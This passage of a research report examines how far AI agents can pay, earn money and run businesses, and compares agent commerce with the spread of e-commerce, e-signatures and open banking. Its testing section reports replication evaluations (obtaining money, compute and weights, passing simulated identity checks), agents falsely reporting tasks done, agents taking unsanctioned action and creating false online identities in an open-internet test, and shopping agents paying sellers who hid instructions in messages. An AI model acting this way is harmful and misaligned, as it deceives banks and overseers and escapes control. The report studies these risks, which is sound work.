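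Meta's assistant, Muse, placed 53 percent of AI agent orders in data from the fraud-prevention company Forter, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Amazon had been blocking Muse since September. A change in Amazon's policy or Meta's plans could noticeably change the total number of agent orders within weeks.

Surveys suggest that people trust AI's advice more than they trust an agent with their money. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 78 percent trusted AI's recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. Mastercard found that more than two-thirds of consumers did not yet trust agentic AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, and both companies sell products for agent shopping, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is. In the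 Australian survey, 37 percent had also tried a "personal AI agent", but they may not have let it pay for anything.

### Instant Checkout's short life

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in ChatGPT in September 2025, tested whether people would buy inside a chatbot. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but the research firm Forrester found that American use of Instant Checkout was low at launch and stayed low. News of the feature's closure came in March 2026.

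Walmart told *Wired* that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for those that required clicking through to its website. Walmart then decided to put its own assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT and planned to offer a persistent basket and loyalty rewards. In a pilot, Sparky's users reportedly bought at about 70 percent of the rate of people using Walmart's website directly.

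Instant Checkout failed even though it had enough potential users and its payments worked. People may have preferred to buy from a shop they knew, or wanted to fill a basket before paying. Users had to confirm each purchase, so the results don't show whether people would let an agent buy while they were away.

OpenAI now focuses on helping users find products, and most shops with an app inside ChatGPT appear to send customers to the shop's own website to pay. According to Forrester, American consumers have a lukewarm but growing interest in having agents buy for them, and men and millennials are the most interested. Stripe, which built Instant Checkout's protocol with OpenAI, acknowledged in its annual letter that some had "overhyped" agentic commerce too early.

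### Alipay's 120 million transactions

Agent-assisted payment has spread much faster in China. In January 2026 the technology company Alibaba connected the payment service Alipay to its AI assistant, Qwen, and let users order from its delivery service, Taobao Instant Commerce. On 13 February, Alipay announced that its AI Pay product had passed 120 million transactions. Forrester notes that most came through Qwen and that people mainly bought food and drink.

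The number of orders is similar to the number of x402 settlements on Base, but a cup of tea costs far more than a typical x402 request. If the average order were $3, the total would be $360 million, about eight times the value of all Base settlements before filtering.

Alibaba also had an advantage over OpenAI because it owned both the assistant and the shop, and the payment service was closely tied to both. No company involved had a reason to refuse the agent, as Amazon refused Comet and Muse. Qwen reportedly had 300 million monthly users, so a few orders each from a minority of them would have been enough to reach 120 million orders.

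Alipay reported its total itself, as a company milestone. Alibaba's protocol supports both immediate payment and *delegated authorisation*, in which the user sets conditions and the agent pays later. The total combines the two, but only delegated authorisation would count as native use. In the first public tests, people bought through a chat with Qwen, so a person was probably present for most of the transactions. These transactions show that many people will order lunch through an AI assistant when it is convenient, but not that they will let it decide alone.

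### How far payments are from a tenth

The bounds for x402 cover 280 days, so multiplying them by 365/280 converts them to annual rates:

- Lower bound: $187,861 × 365 ÷ 280 ≈ $245,000
- Upper bound: $20.3 million × 365 ÷ 280 ≈ $26.4 million

The lower bound on what agents pay is about 0.00002 percent of the roughly $1.2 trillion Americans spend in online shops each year, and the upper bound is about 0.002 percent. At the evening peak on Cyber Monday, according to Adobe, shoppers were spending about $17.5 million a minute, enough to pass the lower bound in less than a second and the upper bound in about a minute and a half.

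This compares sizes and is not a true market share, because x402 buyers can be anywhere and mostly buy data and computing, which retail statistics leave out. The blockchain records also provide a very imprecise starting point for a forecast. Reaching a tenth of US online retail sales would take about 12 doublings from the upper bound and 19 from the lower. If x402 doubled every year, the two bounds would therefore give dates about seven years apart.

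The Black Friday figure is a better starting point for consumer purchases. Agents' share of orders would have to grow 615-fold, a little more than nine doublings, to reach a tenth. The starting share for native use is lower, because people probably approved some of the agents' Black Friday orders at checkout.

Payments by delegated agents are therefore still at the *working* stage, which they reached through x402, and are far from *common* in the United States. AI-assisted orders could already be common in parts of Chinese food delivery. Alibaba would have to publish both the number of orders that agents placed without a person present and the total number of orders to show that native use is common there.

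No one has a usable count of payments by independent agents. But unless Ling and colleagues misclassified some payments, these agents paid other parties at most $20.3 million through x402 on Base during those 280 days.

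## What agents manage in tests: earning money, running a business and meeting identity checks

Agents make very few of the world's purchases, and payment records don't show whether this is because agents can't do the work or because the systems keep them out. Tests can help separate these explanations because their designers choose which obstacles to include. If an agent runs a shop badly even after being given a bank card and a signed lease, access to banking doesn't explain the failure. When the agent has to open the bank account itself, a failure could have either cause.

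### METR's agents of 2023

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wanted to know how close agents were to autonomous replication, including earning money and using it to get computing power. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents from the language models GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). The simpler tasks included searching a computer's files for a password, and the harder ones installing a language model on a rented server and retraining another to handle longer texts.

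The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up. One agent researched the wrong person because two people had the same name.

The agents were particularly weak at opening accounts. They often failed to sign up with web services such as email providers, so Kinniment and colleagues supplied account details for most of the tasks to see what else the agents could do. In one of the 48 runs, an agent encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. A supervisor ended that browsing session, and the agent tried other approaches but did not complete the task.

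The agents failed even when they were given accounts, so in 2023 lack of ability limited them more than lack of access did. Kinniment and colleagues had also chosen tasks easier than replication itself, so failure was good evidence that an agent could not support itself in the real world, but success would have been much weaker evidence that it could.

### RepliBench and the identity check

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a larger test, *RepliBench*. *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. Black, Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models.

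The best of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored more than 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model with an independent 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 52 percent of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). An agent renting a server can usually try again after a mistake, but a bank that has rejected an applicant's documents is unlikely to allow nine more attempts.

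The models tested in AISI's *RepliBench* did best where a service had a clear interface. According to the blog post that accompanied the paper, they could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check, and they struggled to set up copies of themselves that kept running for long periods. AISI expected later models to do substantially better on the KYC check.

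AISI simulated outside services where it could, which kept the tests safe. But a simulated bank is much easier to satisfy than a real one, which can compare a new account with thousands of known frauds, phone the applicant, or close the account a week later. So failing the simulated check is fairly strong evidence that a model could not open a real account, but passing it would be only weak evidence that it could. Passing would not count as native use either, since the task measures how well an agent can deceive a bank.

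The scores may also understate what the models could do. Some models reported a task as finished when they had taken no action, and others detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 percent. Models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions.

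AISI's 2025 RepliBench results on copying are out of date, but it does not seem to have published scores for 2026 models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. This result concerns running copies on devices, so it gives no new information about identity checks at banks.

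Evidence from the live internet is rarer, and some of it is accidental. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 cyber test with open internet access, in which agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one of them set up false online identities, but the person it was trying to influence refused its request. In 2023, METR's agents often failed to open even an email account, so basic sign-up checks are a weaker barrier than they were then.

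### Selling freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human graders then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

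In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or 6 of 240. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Anthropic gave scores of about 21 percent for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

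Better models account for only part of this rise. By July the testers were also giving each agent more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work. A business selling an agent's services would presumably do the same, so the later scores are probably a better guide to what an agent could sell.

They also suggest that the work could earn more than it costs. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project. If it had used the whole budget every time, it would have spent about $950 for each project that a client would accept ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average price. With the same budget and a 41.3 percent success rate, the cost would fall to about $363 per accepted project. Actual costs were probably lower, because the testers set the budget high enough that most projects would not exhaust it. On the other hand, the projects an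 agent completes successfully may be priced below average.

The agent would still need someone to hire and pay it, which the index does not test. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people, so no agent had to find a client, agree a price or chase an invoice. The freelancers they recruited had verified accounts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. An agent would start with no such record. A delegated agent's owner could sell the work under their own name, but an independent agent would have to find clients who would pay in stablecoins without asking who it was.

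An agent trying to earn a living could specialise in the work it does well. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center also found that agents tend to overrate their own output, so an agent choosing its own projects might accept many that it could not complete.

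Holding a job seems harder for agents than completing single commissions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is only one employer, and its work is unusual, but its tasks are closer than those in the freelance index to what a firm would want from an agent it relied on every week.

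### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs' experiments test whether an agent can keep a business running for months. Luna, the agent that runs the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, was originally based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

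Andon Labs removed most of the legal and financial obstacles in advance. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, the company committed to a three-year lease at $7,500 a month ($270,000 in total). It also obtained the permits and formally employs the staff. The shop therefore tests whether an agent can manage a business, but provides almost no evidence about whether an agent could have rented the premises itself.

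The shop opened on 10 April 2026. SFist reported that Luna had failed to schedule any staff for opening day. Visitors found many candles but no price tags, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described the business as "limping along". By 23 April it had lost about $13,000. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that it was still losing money in September, though its employees were content. According to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), about a reporter's visit that month, the shop had no customers.

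The losses alone are weak evidence about Luna's ability. Many new boutiques lose money, and Andon Labs' founders told reporters that they didn't expect a lucrative business. They also didn't open a comparison shop with a human manager and the same budget. Luna's failure to schedule staff is better evidence, because almost any human manager would have remembered to do it.

In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed reminding of it. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) described this as the first time an AI had fired a human. But *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and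 that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey also noted that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. This is a serious weakness in a manager, who has to notice problems without being told about them.

It is hard to tell how much help Luna receives. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post for the shop Andon Market, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the number of decisions is a poor measure of their importance, since one human decision to pay the rent may matter more than 50 orders for greeting cards.

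Andon Labs' Stockholm café had similar problems, although its agent, Mona, handled more of the paperwork. Fortune reported that Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. But in its first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. According to Andon Labs, as quoted by Willison, the baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

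In Mona's case, the wholesalers' systems worked as intended and delivered what the agent ordered, so easier payment would have let it make the same ordering mistakes faster.

Dishonest customers are another difficulty. An earlier vending machine that Andon Labs helped set up in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom went bankrupt after reporters talked its agent into giving away the entire stock. Better payment rules would not have prevented this, because the agent was acting within its authority to set prices.

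### Agents trading in a simulated market

Researchers can run a simulation many times under the same conditions and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a single real shop. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) used simulated markets with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for businesses, discussed what they needed, compared offers and paid with simulated money.

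The strongest models made nearly the best choices available when the search system showed them the right businesses, but their results became much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Some models paid dishonest sellers who hid instructions in their messages.

The experiment is good evidence that the order of offers affected what these agents bought, because the researchers could vary the order and keep everything else the same. It is weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026, which use newer models. It also provides little evidence about access, because every simulated business accepted every agent and nobody had to pass an identity check. If shopping agents still favour the first offer, opening more shops to them would help the agents' owners less than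 one would expect from the wider choice, and sellers would compete to answer first.

### Ability or infrastructure?

Whether delegated agents are limited more by ability or by access depends on the job. Almost any current agent can buy a day of port data for a cent, so the main obstacle is that few sellers accept x402. Ability is the greater limit on running a shop, since Luna had premises, staff and a payment card and still needed people to catch its mistakes. In freelance work, access is starting to matter more as agents improve. In October 2025, a verified account would have been of little use to an agent that failed on 39 projects out of 40, but an agent that succeeds on two projects in five loses income if it cannot find clients or receive payment.

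When work requires a bank account or a verified identity, infrastructure now limits independent agents more than their skills do, because an agent that gets better at design or coding still has no person to name on the bank's form.

None of these tests gave the same agent the same job on real services both with and without supplied accounts, so they don't show how much of the gap better infrastructure would close. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while American banks still apply the 2018 rule on company ownership. If agents keep improving at anything like this rate, the date when they can carry out an activity directly will depend, for more and more activities, on how quickly businesses and legislatures adapt.

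## How fast e-commerce, electronic signatures and open banking spread

Businesses, banks and legislatures have adapted to new ways of buying and making contracts before, and there are statistics on how long some of those changes took. The closest precedents with long records are online shopping, electronic signatures and open banking, which lets a company, with the customer's permission, read a customer's bank account data or start payments from the account.

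Each history starts from an *enabling date*, when a law or published standard first made the practice possible. A successful practice then usually follows a diffusion curve, spreading slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. At 1 percent of the relevant activity it has probably spread beyond enthusiasts, and at 10 percent it is *common*.

### Online shopping took 24 years to reach a tenth of US retail

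The enabling date for online shopping is roughly early 1995. In February, Netscape released SSL, a method of encrypting what a browser sends to a shop, including card numbers. In April, the US government shut down the publicly funded network that had carried much of the internet's traffic and had restricted commercial use. A startup called NetMarket had already sold a Sting album over an encrypted connection in August 1994, and Amazon opened in July 1995.

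Internet News' *Dept. of Commerce Offers E-Commerce Stats* (2000) reported the first official U.S. estimate of online sales: $5.3 billion in the last quarter of 1999, or 0.64 percent of retail sales. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a seasonally adjusted quarterly series, online sales' share reached 1.0 percent in the third quarter of 2000 and 10.0 percent in the first quarter of 2019. Online shopping therefore took about five years from the enabling date to reach 1 percent of retail sales and 24 years to reach 10 percent.

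Growth slowed long before online shopping became common. The online share of retail sales doubled from 1 to 2 percent in three and a half years, but took another five and a half to pass 4 percent and seven more to reach 8 percent. A forecast made in early 2004 that assumed continued doubling every three and a half years would have put the share at 10 percent in 2012, about twice the actual figure.

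Slow home connections, delivery costs and fear of card fraud held online shopping back in its early years, though the Census figures don't show how much each one mattered. The effect of recessions is easier to see. In the year after the third quarter of 2000, as internet companies collapsed, the online share of retail sales rose only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. The share also stalled in 2008, staying at 3.6 percent all year. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026), online sales fell 9 percent in the last quarter of 2008 and did not pass their earlier peak until the second half of 2009.

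The pandemic raised the online share of retail sales from 11.9 to 16.3 percent in the second quarter of 2020, a bigger rise than in the previous four years together. By the second quarter of 2022 the share had slipped to 14.2 percent. Online sales rose from $205 billion to $242 billion over those two years, but spending in physical shops recovered faster. The online share did not pass its 2020 peak until the third quarter of 2025.

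The lockdowns seem mainly to have brought forward a change already under way. The share grew by about 0.7 percentage points a year during the 2010s, and about one point a year in 2018 and 2019. If growth had continued at those rates from the end of 2019, the share would have reached between 15.7 and 17.8 percent by the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau's figure that spring was 16.9 percent.

Online sales made up 17.9 percent of US retail sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (2026). In August, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) had put the second-quarter share at 17.1 percent, but most of the apparent increase comes from a revision of the data. Before seasonal adjustment, the share for the third quarter of 2025 was 15.8 percent in the Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce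 Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) and is now 16.5 percent. The revision barely changed the estimate of online sales, so the Bureau must have lowered its estimate of total retail sales. Online sales are still growing faster than retail sales overall, by 10.4 percent over the year compared with 5.6 percent, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

The choice of denominator matters even more than revisions do. The Bureau's retail total includes cars and petrol, which people seldom buy online, but leaves out online travel services, ticket agencies and financial brokers. Air travel and share trading moved online early, so the online share would probably have reached 10 percent sooner if the total had included them.

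Shopping agents could spread faster than online shops did because they can use existing warehouses, delivery networks and card systems. Their threshold is also lower, since a tenth of online purchases is only about 1.8 percent of US retail sales. But online shops offered many goods that local shops didn't stock, while agents mostly offer to save people time on purchases they can already make, which may be a weaker reason to change habits.

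### The law covered electronic agents in 1999

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws for American states to enact. It gives electronic records and signatures the same legal force as paper ones. It also defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual". Under UETA, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms.

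The drafters had ordinary software in mind. Their examples include a bookseller's website that takes and confirms an order automatically, and a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer, which accepts the order. By this definition, electronic agents have been selling things to people since the first online shops. AI agents add a more capable program on the buyer's side.

A contract normally requires both sides to intend it. When a machine makes the contract, the commissioners said, the intention comes from the people who program and use the machine. They treated an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, but added that AI might one day produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent to fit such agents.

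Congress used nearly the same definition in a nationwide law, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN, 2000). E-SIGN adds that the absence of human review is judged "at the time of the action or response". This is close to the test for native use, under which a person may set conditions in advance and then leave.

An early legal commentary, FindLaw's *The New Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act*, warned that people who sent "e-bots" over the internet might face "enormous, unintended liability". Lawyers now apply the same two statutes to AI agents, for example in Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

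Neither statute settles who should pay for an agent's mistake. UETA can release a person from an error made while dealing with someone else's machine, if the machine offered no chance to correct it. It has no such rule for a person whose own agent orders the wrong thing, so that person has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. UETA does not cover independent agents, because it applies to transactions between two or more "persons", a term that includes companies but not programs.

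For most of the 25 years between these statutes and today's AI agents, no capable agents existed, so the gap is not evidence that people were slow to accept them. A forecast of contracts made by agents should give more weight to the time since agents became capable than to the time since the law allowed such contracts.

### Electronic signatures and the slow mortgage note

States adopted UETA quickly at first. More than 40 had adopted it by 2002, according to Certyneo's *UETA Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, although a vendor's guide is a weak source for the date. The last few took much longer. A Washington State Legislature report counted 47 adopting states, all except Washington, Illinois and New York. Washington followed in 2020, and Illinois became the 49th state to adopt it on 25 June 2021, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption*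 (2021). New York still relies on its own statute.

These delays mattered less than they seem to, because E-SIGN had applied in every state since October 2000. *Washington's Electronic Signature Act* explains that a state could follow UETA instead if it enacted the official version. E-SIGN overrode any other state law where it conflicted with the federal rules or favoured a particular technology. Washington's early law favoured digital signatures, a cryptographic type of electronic signature.

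Congress also kept some limits on electronic documents. Where a law entitles consumers to information in writing, a business can send it electronically only if the consumer consents in a way that reasonably shows they can open the file. Consent given by a shopping agent would show that the agent could open the file, but perhaps not that its user could. E-SIGN also excludes wills, most family law and some important notices, such as those about evictions and product recalls.

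Nobody publishes the share of contracts signed electronically, so it is hard to say when electronic signatures became common. Under UETA, clicking "I agree" on a website can count as a signature, and by that measure electronic signatures spread along with online shopping. They took longer to replace ink on documents that people had always signed by hand, and the best data on this come from American mortgages.

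An *eNote* is an electronic promissory note, the borrower's signed promise to repay a mortgage loan. Lenders often sell these notes, so a buyer must be able to tell which copy is authoritative and who controls it. E-SIGN gave electronic mortgage notes a legal basis in 2000, but the industry also needed a shared register. According to ICE's *MERS eRegistry Brochure*, the industry published requirements for one in 2003 and the register opened in 2004.

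Very few lenders used it for the next 14 years. MERSCORP Holdings' *Growing Volume of eNotes Signals Surge In Digital Mortgages* reports that lenders registered 375 eNotes in the first quarter of 2018, 17,000 in 2018 as a whole, and about 19,000 in the first quarter of 2019. Americans take out millions of mortgages a year, so eNotes' share of new mortgages probably passed 1 percent around the beginning of 2019. It rose from about 3 percent in January 2020 to 6 percent that October, according to Mondo Visione (2020).

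*From momentum to acceleration* (Jusic, 2026) reports that the eNote share rose from about 9.5 percent in early 2025 to nearly 13 percent by the end of the year. It therefore passed 10 percent during 2025, unless it had briefly done so before. This was about 25 years after E-SIGN, but only about six years after the share reached 1 percent. In January 2026 it was 15.19 percent.

The register reached one million eNotes in January 2021, two million in August 2023 and three million in March 2026, according to Gardner (2026), *3 million eNotes*. The second and third million each took 31 months, but eNotes' share of new mortgages still rose because Americans took out far fewer mortgages after interest rates went up in 2022. Gardner writes that adoption is accelerating, which these milestones alone do not show but more recent numbers do. The register held 3,235,712 eNotes by 1 July 2026, according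 to National Mortgage Professional's *MISMO Updates eNote Standard As Digital Mortgage Adoption Tops 3.2M Registered Loans*. It had therefore grown by more than 60,000 a month since March, about twice the earlier average.

Jusic blames the long delay on investors, who were unfamiliar with eNotes and worried about complexity and whether others would accept them. A lender gains little from an eNote it cannot sell. The pandemic then gave lenders a reason to avoid paper, and more of the big buyers began accepting eNotes. Some lenders now use them for 30 to 80 percent of their loans. One lender estimated the savings at 0.05 percent of each loan, or $150 on a $300,000 mortgage. Jusic and Gardner both work for the company that runs the register, so they have a reason to sound optimistic. In May 2026, *Despite Savings, eNotes Struggle to Soar* (Willey, 2026) still described the share of mortgages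 using eNotes as relatively small.

Mortgage notes are an unusually hard case because a lender, a custodian, a financing bank and an investor may all have to accept the same file, whereas an ordinary contract between two firms needs only their agreement. AP2's mandates are more like mortgage notes, since several firms have to handle each one, while x402 needs only a buyer, a seller and a facilitator.

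### Britain's open banking users and payments

Britain's competition regulator ordered the country's nine largest banks to build a common API that licensed companies could use. The system opened on 13 January 2018. The banks had little commercial reason to build something that would help their rivals, so the order probably saved years of negotiation.

Open banking in Britain passed one million users around the start of 2020 and five million around the start of 2022. Britain has about 54 million adults, so open banking reached 1 percent of them in one to two years and 10 percent in about four. The number of users rose from 10 million to 15 million in the year to July 2025, according to Finextra's *UK open banking hits 15 million users*, and had passed 16 million by December, according to Payment Expert's *UK Open banking hits 16 million users with VRPs around the corner* (2025).

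These numbers overstate how many people use open banking. Open Banking Limited counts connections between users and brands and cannot tell when the same person uses several brands, as its *Open Banking in 2025* (2026) explains. Someone who has a budgeting app and also pays a tax bill through open banking may count twice. Open Banking Limited nevertheless described the 15.16 million users of July 2025 as nearly one in three adults. If users averaged 1.5 connections each, the true share would be about 19 percent.

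Payments give a very different picture:

| Month | Open banking payments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 11.4 million | FF News |
| July 2025 | 29.89 million | Finextra |
| June 2026 | 40.16 million | Lagonsin |

The first count comes from FF News' *Open banking reaches 11 million+ payments milestone* and the latest from Lagonsin (2026), in *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls*. Open banking has only just reached 1 percent of the roughly four billion payments that people and businesses in Britain make each month, more than eight years after it opened. Growth has slowed from about 62 percent a year between July 2023 and July 2025 to an annual rate of about 38 percent since.

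Counting API calls would make the system look even busier. There were 2.81 billion calls in June 2026, about 70 for every payment, because most calls only read data such as balances and transactions. An agent might similarly call a service hundreds of times before it buys anything.

The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* describes adoption as steady, with no sudden jump, and lists uncertain pricing and fragmented standards among the obstacles. Both have affected the feature that would be most useful to an agent, the *variable recurring payment*, which lets a company take different amounts within limits the customer has approved once. The nine banks had to offer this from 2022 for moving money between a customer's own accounts. Paying shops or utilities this way required an agreement on what banks could charge, and in December 2025 Payment Expert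 still described the first commercial launch as yet to come. That was almost eight years after a legal order made the banks open their accounts in 2018.

### Europe's directive and America's stalled rule

The EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, required all EU banks to give licensed companies access to customers' accounts from the same day in January 2018. The EU did not impose a common API, so banks and industry groups built different interfaces, and a company that wanted to work across Europe had to support many of them. The detailed security standards applied only from September 2019. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on replacement rules that would ban some of the obstacles banks had put in the way of outside companies. Unlike Britain, the EU has no official data series on the number of open banking users, so it is unclear when open banking became common there.

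American law gave consumers a right to their financial data in 2010 but left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Bureau did not finish its rule until October 2024, and banks sued immediately. In 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and that October a federal court barred it from enforcing the existing version in the meantime. The largest banks would otherwise have had to comply from April 2026.

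The Bureau estimated that at least 100 million Americans had given an outside company access to their accounts before the rule. In the early years, customers usually gave the company their bank password, and its software logged in and read the screens. Large banks later agreed to provide APIs, partly to stop this. Agents that log in to their users' accounts today could push sellers towards machine interfaces in the same way, if the sellers would rather manage the traffic than block it. Widespread use can come before a clear legal right, as it did in the United States, so a forecast based on legislation alone could give a date that is much too late.

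### Pix and the power of a mandate

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. A user can send money at any hour using the recipient's phone number, email address or QR code, and it arrives within seconds. The central bank runs the system and writes its rules. It required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 customer accounts to take part, and made most payments free for individuals.

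By February 2022, about two-thirds of Brazilian adults had sent or received money through Pix. Pix accounted for a tenth of the country's non-cash payments within about a year and roughly half by 2025. No other payment system discussed here has spread nearly as fast.

High fees for ordinary bank transfers also helped Pix spread, as did emergency aid during the pandemic, which brought millions of Brazilians their first digital accounts. A comparison with the United States still suggests that compulsory membership made a large difference. The Federal Reserve launched its own instant payment system, FedNow, in July 2023 and let banks choose whether to join. FedNow handled about 1.5 million payments in 2024, while Pix handled more than 60 billion. The mandate cannot account for the whole gap, because Americans already had several popular payment apps.

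A central bank could use the same power to make banks accept payments by delegated agents, but some features might still arrive later. Pix did not offer automatic recurring payments, which a user approves in advance, until June 2025. Such a requirement also could not make shops admit agents to their websites. It would not help independent agents, because every Pix user needs an account with a bank or payment company that has checked their identity.

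### The payment standards that failed

Several companies in the 1990s tried to build what x402 now offers, a way to pay a few cents or less for a web page. DigiCash, founded by the cryptographer David Chaum, developed digital coins. The customer's computer generated a random serial number, and the bank signed the number without seeing it and deducted the coin's value from the customer's account. When a shop deposited the coin, the bank could check that it was genuine and had not been spent before, but could not tell which customer it came from. An American bank began issuing the coins in 1995, and DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

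Millicent, a system from the computer maker Digital Equipment, was designed for payments as small as a tenth of a cent. Contacting a bank for each payment would have cost too much, so buyers got *scrip* from a broker. Each piece of scrip was an electronic voucher that only one seller accepted, and that seller could check it without contacting anyone else. Another company, CyberCash, offered a wallet for payments of 25 cents or more. None of these systems became a normal way to pay on the web.

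The 1997 version of HTTP reserved code 402 for payments but did not explain how to use it. Two years later, the World Wide Web Consortium published a draft format for links that readers would pay a small fee to follow. But publishing a standard was not enough to get people to use it. Few sites accepted payment wallets, so buyers had little reason to install one, which in turn gave sites little reason to accept them. Advertising also let sites offer their pages for free.

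Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, identified a further problem, which he called mental transaction costs. Deciding whether an article is worth two cents takes effort, and for most people that effort outweighs the two cents at stake. If this was the main reason for the failures, x402 has a better chance, since an agent can make thousands of such decisions without tiring. With stablecoins, buyers also don't need to hold a different currency for each system. But x402 still has to attract buyers and sellers at the same time, as the tiny earnings of most sellers in Coinbase's catalogue suggest.

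A standard can fail even when large companies back it, as Secure Electronic Transaction (SET) did. Visa and Mastercard published it in 1997 with help from IBM, Microsoft, Netscape and others. SET linked a shopper's order to the payment with a *dual signature*, so the shop could check the order without seeing the card number and the bank could check the payment without seeing what the shopper had bought. Almost 30 years later, AP2 uses paired mandates for a similar purpose, also with support from the card networks.

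SET required shoppers to install wallet software and obtain a digital certificate, and merchants and banks needed new systems too. SSL was already in every major browser and required nothing from the shopper. It protected the card number only on its way to the shop and did not prove who was using the card, but merchants decided this was good enough, and the card networks abandoned SET within a few years. AP2 could also be abandoned if merchants find that an ordinary card token with a spending limit is good enough for agents. One advantage it has over SET is that shoppers can now sign a mandate with a fingerprint on their phone.

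### Lags between the stages

The table gives the year each practice reached each stage, with the number of years since the enabling date in brackets. Dates marked "about" are estimates.

| Practice and denominator | Permitted | Working | 1 percent | Common (10 percent) | Default (50 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, share of US retail sales | 1995 | 1994–95 (0) | 2000 (5) | 2019 (24) | Not after 31 years |
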